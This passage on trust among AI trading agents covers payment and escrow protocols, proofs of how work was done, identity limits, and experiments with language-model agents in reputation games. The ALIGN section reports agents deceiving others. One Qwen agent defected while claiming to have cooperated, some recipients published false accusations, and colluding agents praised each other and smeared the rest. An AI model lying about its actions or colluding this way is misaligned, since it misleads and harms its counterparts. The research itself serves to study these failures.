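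The parties could fall back on ordinary law if they can prove what they agreed to. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court cases, and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol for this purpose. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the buyer's agent retrieves the terms before it commits, and the software records a fingerprint of them with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, so if they later disagree, either can recalculate the fingerprint to show which terms applied. The terms can also specify which country's law governs the deal and who will hear a dispute.

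The Association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The furniture maker could prove that it had ordered a legal translation under Portuguese law, but it would still have to show that the translation was bad and find someone to claim against. The x401 protocol could help it find that party. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, x401 lets an online service demand proof of who authorised an agent's actions. The IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft whose October 2025 version was due to expire in April 2026, proposes a machine-readable format for disputes. Even with these tools, few firms would start an international case over a 100-euro translation.

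### Escrow and its price

In escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the buyer's money until the work arrives. Without it, one side has to pay or deliver first. *TessPay* (2026) criticises x402 for making the buyer pay before it gets a response, which is risky for expensive work. Paying afterwards moves the risk to the seller.

Tests in *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, found problems both when service came before payment and when payment came first. When the testers disrupted payment at the wrong moment, a service recorded a request as completed although the payment had failed. Upfront payment prevented this, but the buyer could be charged and receive nothing, and retrying did not restore the service.

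In *TessIndex* (2026), the escrow pays only after independent verifiers agree that the work meets its conditions. Their voting procedure tolerates a limited share of dishonest verifiers, but this protection fails if one party can register most of them.

Automatic checks work well where the conditions are precise. In *SoK*'s tests, such a check blocked all 12 invalid payments and removed the marketplace operator's power to reject good work directly. When providers could start the check themselves, they were paid for all 64 outputs that met the requirements, even though the operator never responded. The same check would protect a translator from a client that accepts the text and refuses to pay, but only if software could recognise a good translation.

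Escrow costs too much for very small payments because it needs at least two transfers, one in and one out. At the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues used for x402, two transfers cost 3.4 cents, while the median x402 payment was one cent. Some escrows cost more. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes one, shared by every job on a system called ACP, that also deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator.

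Several designs reduce the cost of making a payment. *Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) describes a system in which an operator handles payments of a fraction of a cent and periodically records only their net effect on a blockchain. A dishonest operator can leave payments out, but it can't take more from a buyer than the buyer signed for. A seller can prove that a promised payment is missing, which halts the system and lets everyone withdraw their finalised balances. These safeguards don't cover the quality of what the buyer receives.

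For small purchases, limiting each loss may be enough. The furniture maker's agent could pay for its forty pages one at a time, at 2.50 euros each, and stop the first time a page fails to arrive. The advisory guidance in the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* similarly recommends escrow for high-value commitments, and checks before or around payment for large numbers of cheap transactions, where a dispute would cost more than it could recover.

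### Proving how the work was done

A deposit scheme requires less judgment if the translator can prove how it produced the result. The simplest proof is re-execution, in which another agent runs the same model on the same text and compares the two results. A full check takes at least as much computing as the original job. Random checks cost less but require larger deposits. Suppose a second run costs $10 and always reveals cheating, which would gain the translator $50. Checking every job costs $10 per job and requires a $50 deposit, while randomly checking one job in ten costs an average of $1 per job but requires a $500 deposit.

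Re-execution works best for programs that always give the same output. Language models' output is often partly random, and small differences in rounding between computers can change the text. The agents can fix the random choices in advance, but the checker may still have to allow some differences, which a cheat could exploit. The checker also needs access to the model and the confidential contract. If the results match, the buyer knows that the translator ran the promised model on the right text, but both runs may contain the same mistranslation.

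Hardware attestation avoids the second run. A secure chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it is about to run and signs the fingerprint with a key that is meant to stay inside the chip. The buyer's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the promised program. This adds far less computing than re-execution, but the translator needs suitable hardware, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who extracts the key can falsely attest that a program ran.

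TRACE, an open standard for such evidence, covers which program ran, which policies applied and what kinds of data were involved. WAM's *TII joins TRACE as founding collaborator to advance sovereign AI trust* (2026) reports that the standard's founding collaborators include the chipmakers AMD and Intel. The report describes what participants expect from the standard but gives no measurements of its cost or resistance to attack.

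The third technique is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The translator first publishes a fingerprint of its model. After translating the contract, the translator proves that a model with that fingerprint turned this Portuguese text into this Japanese text. The buyer can check the proof without seeing or running the model, so the translator can't secretly substitute a cheaper one.

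Proofs take little computing to check. According to American Express (2026), one common type takes up about 200 bytes whatever it proves. Producing a proof is harder, because every calculation in the model has to be converted into a form the proof system can handle. A large language model performs billions of calculations for each word, and proving them takes far more computing than running the model. The 200-byte type also depends on a one-time setup by several parties, and attackers who compromise that setup can produce fake proofs.

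None of these techniques shows that the translation is good. Reid and colleagues note that in legal work a qualified practitioner has to assess its quality.

The furniture maker could hire such a person to check a random sample. Suppose the contract has 100 clauses, the translator has altered one, and the expert checks five. The chance of catching the alteration is 5%, so the deposit has to be twenty times the gain. If a supplier would pay the translator 1,000 euros to alter the clause, a 100-euro job would need a 20,000-euro deposit. Checking every clause would lower the deposit to 1,000 euros, but the firm would have to pay an expert to read the whole contract. Agents can publish the results of such checks, for example in ERC-8004's validation registry, but someone competent still has to do them.

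### One identity per person

Friedman and Resnick propose tackling whitewashing directly by limiting each person to one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per market. Anyone who uses it can't escape its record, so other members can trust newcomers who have one and distrust everyone who doesn't. In their model, this produces as much cooperation as permanent names would, without an entry fee.

An intermediary has to check that each person applies only once, but a blind signature lets it do this without learning which identifier they get. In a small example, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3. Ana wants a signature on the number 4, which stands for her new public key. She picks a secret number, 8, and sends the intermediary the remainder of 4 × 8³, which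 is 2. The intermediary checks that Ana has not applied before and returns the remainder of 2⁷, which is 29.

Ana then removes her secret number by finding the number that leaves 29 when she multiplies it by 8. That number is 16, and since 16³ leaves 4, it is a valid signature on her key. The intermediary has seen only 2 and 29, so with numbers of realistic size it can't connect Ana to the key she later uses. If a new identifier appeared right after her request, it could still guess that the identifier was hers, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random time before using the key.

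The harder part is establishing that two applicants are different people, which is called proof of personhood. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggest "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one online identity. If different towns hold their parties at the same time, nobody can attend two. World ID scans a person's iris, turns the scan into a code and compares the code with those of earlier applicants. Other systems rely on government documents or on members vouching for each other.

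All of these methods reduce privacy or convenience. Parties require people to turn up at a fixed time. Iris scans need special devices, and people have to trust whoever handles the scans, since nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Document-based systems exclude people who have no documents. A strict limit of one identity per person also needs an exception for people who lose their key, which fraudsters may try to exploit.

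Proof of personhood alone does not stop Mondego from writing its own reviews. If each reviewing agent only has to show that it acts for some person, Mondego's owner can use one credential for forty agents. Other agents have to be able to recognise that those forty are tied to the same credential.

A nullifier can do this without revealing the owner's name. The agent's software combines a secret in the credential with the name of the market to produce a code that is always the same in that market but different elsewhere. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the code comes from a valid credential, without showing which one. Forty reviews from one owner's agents would then carry the same code, and a buyer could count them as one. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes nullifiers and anonymous reviews for agents that use ERC-8004. However, anyone can link everything the owner's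 agents do in that market, unless the system allows a different code for each seller they review.

Owners can also rent out their credentials. If forty people each accept 20 euros to let Mondego use theirs, forty false reviews cost 800 euros. That is much more than forty new keys would cost, but a large contract might justify it. A firm may also have good reason to run hundreds of agents, which complicates the count further. The identity company Idemia, whose paper Biometric Update describes, would let a legal entity take the place of a verified person.

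### A research bet on verifiable claims

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre, hypothesises that cryptographic proofs will let AI agents reach agreements that people, or agents without such proofs, would not. It announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

In the Centre's example, a manufacturer's agent is considering a new supplier. The supplier's agent claims that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records that would support these claims are confidential. Human auditors can inspect them, but the Centre considers this too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

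A proof might make a deal possible by making the manufacturer more confident in a supplier's claims. Suppose the manufacturer gains 300 euros if the claims are true and loses 1,000 if they are false. It should accept only if it thinks the chance they are true is above 1,000/1,300, or about 77%. If it thinks half of all unknown suppliers are lying, it will refuse even an honest one. A proof that raised its estimate to 95% would let both sides gain.

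CCTI plans to build this in two steps. First, attestations would tie data to its source. For example, an electricity meter might sign its own readings. Zero-knowledge proofs would then combine the signed data to answer the buyer's question, such as whether emissions were below a limit, without revealing the readings. The Centre also wants agents to assess such evidence, negotiate terms and prove how they reached their conclusions.

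The weak point is likely to be the connection with the physical world. A signature can show that a particular meter produced a reading, but not that the supplier connected the meter to all of its machines. Someone has to install and inspect the meter, and the buyer has to trust that person or find further evidence. The Centre aims to do without trusted intermediaries, so it will have to show how far it can reduce the need for such trust.

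The hypothesis is untested, and the Centre has published no results. A fair test would have the same agents negotiate with and without proofs, include suppliers that lie, and count bad deals as well as agreements. ARIA is paying for an arena where such tests might happen. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes a contract of up to £10 million for the arena, where open competitions would test AI systems, as part of a trust programme worth nearly £50 million.

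## Do language-model agents make good use of reputation?

The reputation formulas described so far fix in advance how much each rating counts. A language-model agent could instead read past clients' reviews, compare them and decide whom to deal with, and it could write reviews of its own. Researchers have tested whether such agents can keep one another honest this way, mostly in simple games where one agent can give up something of its own to help another.

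If two agents will never meet again, the one that receives help can't return it. The helper benefits only if others hear about the help and treat the helper well. Helping those who have helped others is called indirect reciprocity, and the usual test for it is the repeated donation game. In each round, a donor either cooperates, paying a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, or defects and keeps its money. The two then switch roles, and each moves on to a partner it hasn't met before.

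If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, each agent gains 4 points for every two rounds it plays when everyone cooperates, and nothing when everyone defects. But whatever the others do, a donor saves a point in the current round by defecting.

### When helping a stranger pays

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* when agents that care only about their own payoff would cooperate. If everyone knows which round is the last, the donor in that round gains nothing from a good reputation and defects. The donor in the round before can't change that outcome, so it defects too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. This holds even if everyone sees every action. Agents also defect in an endless game if only the donor and the recipient know what happened, because no later partner can reward the donor for cooperating.

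Cooperation becomes possible if the game has no known end and each recipient tells everyone what the donor did. It then depends on the discount factor *γ*, which is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. Suppose agents help anyone whom nobody has reported for defecting, and refuse everyone else. An agent that always donates pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* again in the round after, and so on. Its total is:

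−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*²)

A donor that defects gets nothing from then on, so donating is worthwhile if the discount factor *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in the example. Permanent cooperation is worth about 198 points when *γ* is 0.99 and 2 points when it is 0.5, but it loses half a point when *γ* is 0.1.

Cooperation is then an equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by being the only one to change its behaviour. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a lone donor among defectors gives and gets nothing back. So public gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

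The published proof has a gap. Under its strategy, a donor that refuses a known defector is itself reported for defecting, and everyone then refuses to help it. It would do better to give the defector a point and keep its good reputation, but then nobody would punish defectors. The condition on *γ* still works if refusing a defector doesn't harm a donor's reputation, and if a defector can restore its own by helping someone in good standing. A donor then gives up *c* now and gains *γb* in the next round. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reviews older theory in which every norm that keeps cooperation stable allows such "justified punishment". Agents therefore have to consider both whether a donor refused and whom it refused.

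In the proof, recipients also have no incentive to tell the truth. A recipient never meets the same donor again, so its report doesn't affect its own payoff. Even a small benefit from lying, such as harming a competitor, would make lying the better choice.

### Gossip in ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN to see what language-model agents do in practice. Each interaction has an actor, a witness that observes the action, and an audience made up of all the other agents. In the donation game, the recipient is the witness. It chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and broadcasts a message of fewer than 150 words, which goes into a permanent log that every agent can read.

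Before a donor decides, its language model receives the rules, the log and a record of the donor's own past dealings. It then gives a decision with a short reason. ALIGN has no formula for discounting unreliable witnesses, so the model has to detect when a report contradicts the donor's own experience and give less weight to that witness's other reports.

The prompts instruct each agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They don't instruct it to cooperate, but they state that the recipient will publish a message that all future agents can see. In the main tests, they also explain how to look for an equilibrium. The agents therefore don't have to work out for themselves that reputation might matter.

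Each population had nine agents and played 36 rounds. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so every pair met once and each agent made only four decisions as a donor. In the "endless" games, the experimenters told the agents in the prompts that play would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors cooperated, averaged over five runs. The discount factor was 0.99 except in the last column.

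| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip | Endless, gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
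| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model. Self-interested agents should cooperate only in the second column, and DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini did almost exactly that. Zhu and colleagues class the last four models in the table as reasoning models, and conclude that such models cooperate when it benefits them and otherwise don't. Kimi is a partial exception because it cooperated about half the time at a discount factor of 0.1. When there was gossip, GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated, whether or not it benefited from doing so. Its partners would welcome this, but its principal might not, because an agent that gives regardless of the incentives is easy to exploit.

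The averages for Gemini and Qwen have standard errors of 22 and 24 percentage points, close to the largest possible with only five runs. Most runs must therefore have ended near full cooperation or near full defection, the two equilibria that the theory allows, rather than near the average.

Small changes in the set-up also had large, inconsistent effects. When Zhu and colleagues removed the step in which agents reflect on past rounds and remember their conclusions, Kimi and Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 60% to 98%. In a similar game where both partners choose at the same time, Llama cooperated 17% of the time instead of 94%. A good result in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model will be a reliable partner in another.

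### Words, signals and false reports

Zhu and colleagues argue that written gossip works better than a bare rating because it also conveys what the community expects. To test this, they limited recipients to sending a 1 or a 0. The prompts explained that 1 meant approval in some runs and left the meaning open in others. In a separate test, recipients wrote messages as usual, but donors could also publish their own accounts of what they had done.

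| Model | Written gossip | 1 or 0, meaning explained | 1 or 0, meaning open | Written gossip plus donors' own reports | Honest reports by donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% | 49% |
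| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% | 97% |

A shared understanding of the signals clearly matters. The rate for o4-mini fell from 99% to 20% when the prompts didn't explain the signals, and one of its agents reasoned that an uninterpreted signal couldn't bring it any credible reward. The advantage of words over explained signals is much less certain. Four models did as well with a 1 or a 0 as with words, and the drops in the other four are no more than about 1.2 times their statistical uncertainty. A plain rating may be enough in a game with two possible actions, but someone reviewing a translated contract has more to convey, such as good prose with an error in the delivery clause.

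Cooperation suffered more when donors could describe their own actions. It stayed above 70% in five models but fell to 22% or less in the other three. A Qwen agent explained that, with no track record to contradict it in the first round, it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave others unsure whom to believe. Every Qwen agent defected in every round, so all ended with nothing. Zhu and colleagues present the results as evidence of robustness, but three of the eight models failed when donors could describe their own actions, as agents in an open network always can.

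Some recipients also published false reports without being told to. One Gemini agent received nothing but publicly thanked the donor for cooperating. A Qwen agent received a donation but accused the donor of defecting and urged others to refuse that donor. Other agents can't tell from the log whether a false accusation is a mistake or a lie, and it damages the donor's reputation either way. Most models maintained high cooperation in the main test despite occasional such errors.

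ALIGN also did fairly well against planned attacks. In one test, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted anything. The others donated to it less and less as complaints accumulated, although the early donors had already lost their money. In another test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and made false complaints about the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents earned more on average than the colluders. This makes the attack unattractive, but the false complaints may still have harmed the ordinary agents. The test also had only two colluders, while one party could run hundreds of identities in an open network.

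### A market with reviews

The test most like the translation job had six sellers and six buyers. A seller chose between high quality, which cost it 1 point to produce, and low quality, which cost nothing. Without knowing the quality, the buyer bought a customised product for 3 points, a standard one for 1 point, or nothing. A customised product was worth 6 points to the buyer if the quality was high and 3 if it was low. The buyer then published a review.

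With DeepSeek Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and buyers chose the customised product 95% of the time instead of 8%. Sellers' average payoff rose from 1.06 to 1.91 points and buyers' from 1.06 to 2.93. Kimi's sellers also offered high quality 99% of the time, up from 26%, but its buyers remained cautious and bought the customised product only 38% of the time. Kimi's sellers earned less than they had without reviews. Among GPT-4o mini agents, reviews made little difference.

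A market therefore needs sellers that protect their reputations, and buyers that can recognise quality and reward those sellers. In this experiment, the software showed each buyer exactly what quality the seller had supplied before the buyer wrote its review. The furniture maker's agent wouldn't have this information, and it can't judge legal Japanese itself. The results therefore apply better to goods that a buyer can check after delivery, such as computer code with tests.

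### What earlier experiments supplied

In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, twelve agents played twelve rounds of a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. In each of ten generations, the half with the most resources survived, and six new agents joined after reading the survivors' strategies. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those on GPT-4o. The Claude populations developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish agents that took without giving, while the GPT-4o populations became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

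The system showed each donor the recipient's past behaviour, so these agents didn't have to gossip, and none of them could lie about that behaviour or leave anything out. The experiment therefore tested whether agents act sensibly on an accurate record, not whether they can produce one. Zhu and colleagues criticise this central supply of information and add that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a game with a fixed end. The second criticism is weaker, because Vallinder and Hughes never told the agents how many rounds they would play.

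*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that leaves more to the agents. Each agent describes others in words and gives them a score from −1 to 1. It updates these opinions after dealing with another agent or hearing gossip about it, then decides whether to keep or cut their link. It also keeps an opinion of its own standing. RepuNet sustained cooperation in three games where cooperation collapsed without it. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

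Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so it doesn't show that purely self-interested ones would cooperate. Its rules also prevent an agent from forming a link to someone it knows only from gossip. Reputation in RepuNet can therefore help an agent drop a bad partner, but not choose a good one among strangers, as the furniture maker needs to. Ren and colleagues also found that the agents, unlike people, preferred to share good news about others, so a buyer that relies on such gossip may hear too little about bad work.

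ALIGN still depends on some central help, though less than either of these systems. All the agents see the same complete log, and only an agent that took part in an interaction can report on it. In an open network, someone would have to store the log and check that each reviewer was a real client. The log would also soon be too long for a language model to read in full. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner, which would give whoever runs the retrieval some influence over what agents learn.

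### What agents gain from gossip

Two other studies from 2026 use agents that learn by trial and error, not language models. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), fifteen agents play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five that change every round. The agents learn to defect when there is no reputation, but cooperate in about 95% of rounds when there is, whether their gossip reaches a few agents or all of them.

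This high rate is weak evidence that gossip can make selfish agents cooperate, because the software adds each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. If everyone else cooperates, an agent that also cooperates earns 2 points plus 1 for a perfect reputation, for a total of 3. An agent that always defects earns 3 points but loses 1 when its reputation reaches −1, for a total of 2. Cooperating therefore earns more even if no other agent ever acts on the reputation. The owner of a real translation agent would have no reason to build in such a reward.

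Wu and Silva's other game, Harvest, shows a disadvantage of spreading gossip widely. Ten agents gather apples, which stop growing back if an area is picked bare, and they can temporarily remove one another from play. Reputation more than doubled the average harvest, from about 50 apples to over 110. The harvest was largest when gossip reached everyone, but it was shared less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone then repeatedly removed any agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gains and avoided this problem. All the agents reported their opinions truthfully, so the comparison doesn't show which reach of gossip is safest when some agents lie.

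*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that uses gossip purely for its own benefit. The agent observes the other agents and models how each one responds to reputation. It then calculates how a change in its actions or reports would affect everyone's reputations and, eventually, its own payoff. In one test, one partner was more generous when both sides had good reputations, and another always defected. The agent had to earn a good reputation and also use its reports to improve the first partner's. It reached 99% of a reference payoff based on full cooperation.

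When no two agents could meet twice, the learner reached only 79%, and it came to give the same report whatever the other agent had done, so its reports carried no information. This matches the weakness in Zhu and colleagues' theory, where a recipient that will never meet the donor again gains nothing by reporting honestly.

The language-model agents in ALIGN mostly reported honestly under the same rule, so something other than the payoffs probably explains this. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have picked up human assumptions about reputation and punishment from their training text. If so, the honesty is useful but fragile, because an owner who profits from false reviews can change the instructions or the model. The learner studied by Lin and colleagues shows that an agent can use gossip effectively for its own ends without such habits.

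### Names that nobody can change

These experiments used small populations, and the language models tested by Zhu and colleagues and by Vallinder and Hughes date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may follow incentives more closely, as most of the reasoning models in ALIGN did. They would then be more likely to cooperate where reputation has real consequences and to cheat where it doesn't. Population size also matters. Vallinder and Hughes cite the result that basic indirect reciprocity requires *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, *q* must exceed 20%. This is easy to achieve among nine agents that share a log, but much harder among thousands of strangers.

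None of the five designs lets agents create new identities, and the researchers decide who takes part. In the donation game, an agent could gain a lot by whitewashing. Suppose everyone helps any agent without a complaint against it, and a defector takes a new name before each turn as recipient. With a discount factor of 0.99, the defector would gain about 249 points over an endless game, compared with 198 for an honest agent. Refusing to help newcomers would stop this, but every agent in ALIGN starts as a newcomer, so cooperation would never begin.

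False identities would also undermine the log. In ALIGN, every report follows an interaction that the experimenters arranged, so an agent can't invent customers to praise it. In an open network, a translator could use false identities to fill the log with praise, and a buyer that had never hired the translator would have no experience of its own to check that praise against.

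## How can agents rely on what they say to each other?

The furniture maker's agent asks whether its contract can be ready by Friday, and Tejo, the translation agent, answers "Yes, Friday is fine." That could be a forecast, an offer or a binding promise. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust partly as the belief that another party "will do what it says it will", and the furniture maker's agent can't judge whether Tejo will do so until both agree on which of the three Tejo's answer was.

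### From beliefs to public commitments

Early agent languages labelled every message to make its meaning clear. In KQML, a language from a US defence research programme, an agent could "tell" another a fact or "ask" it a question. FIPA ACL, a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined its labels in formal logic. An agent could "inform" another that a file was ready only if it believed this, did not believe that the other already knew, and intended the other to believe it.

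In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can inspect an unfamiliar agent's beliefs and intentions. Different builders' agents work differently, and many contain nothing an inspector could identify as a belief. If Tejo reports that the text is finished when it isn't, the buyer can find out that the report was false, but not whether Tejo believed it. The buyer therefore can't show that Tejo broke the rules of the language, and a standard is of little use if nobody can test compliance.

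The definitions also ruled out ordinary business talk. An agent that ended a negotiation by repeating "So the price is 100 euros" would break the rule against telling others what they already know. Promises were also hard to express, because both languages reduced every message to a statement or a request. The objection applies even more to agents that run on language models, and A2A lets these agents keep their internal workings hidden.

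Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Auctions already work this way, since a bidder owes the price whether or not they meant to buy. Agents can even partly check each other's sincerity. If a market requires sellers to quote everyone the same price within the same hour, two buyers can compare quotes and catch a seller that breaks the rule, without seeing its code. In a later essay, Singh credits the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi with helping to develop this social view of agents.

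*Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) proposes dropping the fixed set of message labels, because standard meanings rarely suit a particular application and developers end up adding their own without documenting them. A translation market would instead define its own messages, such as "quote" or "accept", by the commitments each one creates.

### One commitment from offer to breach

Researchers often write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. Tejo's offer could be written as C(Tejo, furniture maker, 100 euros in escrow by noon on Wednesday, forty-page Japanese file delivered by 17:00 on Friday).

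| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| On Monday, Tejo signs and sends the offer | Conditional: Tejo doesn't owe the file yet |
| On Tuesday, the furniture maker pays 100 euros into escrow | Active: Tejo owes the file |
| Tejo delivers the file at 16:20 on Friday | Discharged |
| No file has arrived by 17:00 on Friday | Breached |
| Or the furniture maker never pays, and Wednesday noon passes | Expired, with nobody at fault |

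The furniture maker can also release Tejo from the commitment. If Tejo passes the job to another agent, the rules have to specify whether Tejo is still responsible for a missed deadline.

Anyone who has the signed offer, the escrow record and the delivery receipt can work out the state of the commitment without knowing what Tejo intended. A complaint about a missed deadline is therefore much easier to check than an ordinary bad review.

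However, others must be able to observe the result, which rules out "an accurate translation". If the furniture maker pays at 11:59 and Tejo hears about it at 12:02, they may also disagree about whether the commitment ever became active, unless the offer specifies whose clock counts. Breaking a commitment hurts Tejo only if it has a deposit or a reputation to lose.

### Rules for a conversation

The kind of conversation also affects what a sentence commits an agent to. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six main kinds of conversation in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*.

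| Dialogue | Starting point | In the translation job |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One side knows something the other needs | The buyer asks which legal terms Tejo can handle |
| Inquiry | Neither side knows the answer | Both try to establish what clause 14 means |
| Persuasion | The two sides disagree | Tejo defends a term that the buyer doubts |
| Negotiation | Their interests conflict | They bargain over the fee |
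| Deliberation | They have to decide what to do | They plan which pages to finish first |
| Eristic | They are hostile to each other | They quarrel about who caused a delay |

The statement "Clause 14 will be difficult" is an answer in an information-seeking dialogue, but in a negotiation it may be an argument for a higher fee. A buyer's agent that mistakes such an argument for an answer will give the statement too much weight.

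In 2002 the computer scientists Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons set out a formal framework that treats conversations between agents as dialogue games. Each game has rules for how a dialogue opens and ends, which moves agents may make and when, and what obligations a move creates.

In a simple persuasion game, Tejo might assert that its translation of the delivery clause is correct. The claim goes into Tejo's commitment store, a public list of the claims it has to defend. If the buyer challenges the claim, Tejo must give a reason or retract it, and can't just repeat it. The reason goes into the store too, so the buyer can challenge it next. Tejo must retract any claim in its store before asserting something that contradicts it. The game ends when Tejo retracts the original claim or the buyer concedes it.

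Each agent can check whether the other has followed these rules, so it can detect evasion and contradiction. But a consistent liar can follow every rule. The duty to give reasons is also a weaker safeguard against a language model, which can easily produce a plausible reason for almost any claim.

### Which claims survive an argument

After several challenges, the buyer's agent has a set of conflicting arguments and must decide which to accept. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published an influential method in 1995. It ignores the content of the arguments and looks only at which ones attack which others. Suppose the buyer has received three:

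- **A**, from Tejo: the delivery clause is correct because it uses the standard legal term.
- **B**, from a reviewing agent: the clause is wrong because that term refers to the date of dispatch, while the original refers to arrival.
- **C**, from a glossary service: B relies on an outdated glossary.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. In the most cautious version of Dung's method, the agent first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, here C. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, here B. Because B was A's only attacker, the agent accepts A and keeps the clause. If two arguments attack each other and no accepted argument attacks either one, this version accepts neither.

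One way to include trust is to let an attack succeed only if the buyer trusts its source at least as much as the source of the argument under attack. Suppose the buyer's trust is 0.6 for Tejo, 0.8 for the reviewer and 0.3 for the glossary service. C's attack on B now fails, so B stands and defeats A. The buyer should therefore reject the clause, although the arguments are the same as before.

This rule can also protect a respected agent from valid criticism. If the buyer's trust in Tejo were 0.85, B's attack would fail even if the reviewer were right. The trust values should therefore describe how well each source knows the point in dispute.

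One advantage of Dung's method over counting reviews is that fifty Sybils repeating C have no more effect than one agent stating it. But without trust values, a single unanswered objection is enough to defeat B, and any newcomer with a language model can write one in seconds. Someone also has to decide whether C really undermines B. When the arguments are in ordinary language, another language model will usually make that judgement.

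### When unverified talk carries information

Suppose only Tejo knows how many hours of legal checking the contract needs, and to the buyer any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Tejo also sells the checking, so it would like the buyer to pay for 5 hours more than necessary. Economists call Tejo's messages cheap talk because the buyer can't verify them or punish a lie.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version of their model, in which each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the buyer does and what that side wants the buyer to do.

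The buyer can't rely on exact figures from Tejo. If it believed them, Tejo would add 5 hours to the true number, and if it subtracted 5 to compensate, Tejo would add 10. Rough categories can work, because even the smallest exaggeration would then raise the buyer's estimate by much more than Tejo wants.

Suppose Tejo can only call a job "light", "medium" or "heavy", and the buyer pays for the middle of the range that each word covers. At the border between two ranges, Tejo must be equally happy with either word. If the border is at *t* hours, with a range *v* hours wide below it and one *w* hours wide above it, the buyer would pay for *t* − *v*/2 or *t* + *w*/2 hours, and Tejo wants to be paid for *t* + 5. His preferred figure is halfway between the buyer's two figures only if (*w* − *v*)/4 = 5, so each range has to be 20 hours wider than the one below it. Three ranges that add up to 100 hours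 are therefore 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3 hours wide.

| Tejo's word | Hours the job needs | Hours the buyer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| Heavy | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

If the job needs 10 hours, Tejo would like the buyer to pay for 15. Saying "light" gets Tejo 8.3 hours less than it wants, but saying "medium" would get it 15 hours more than it wants, so Tejo does best by truthfully saying "light".

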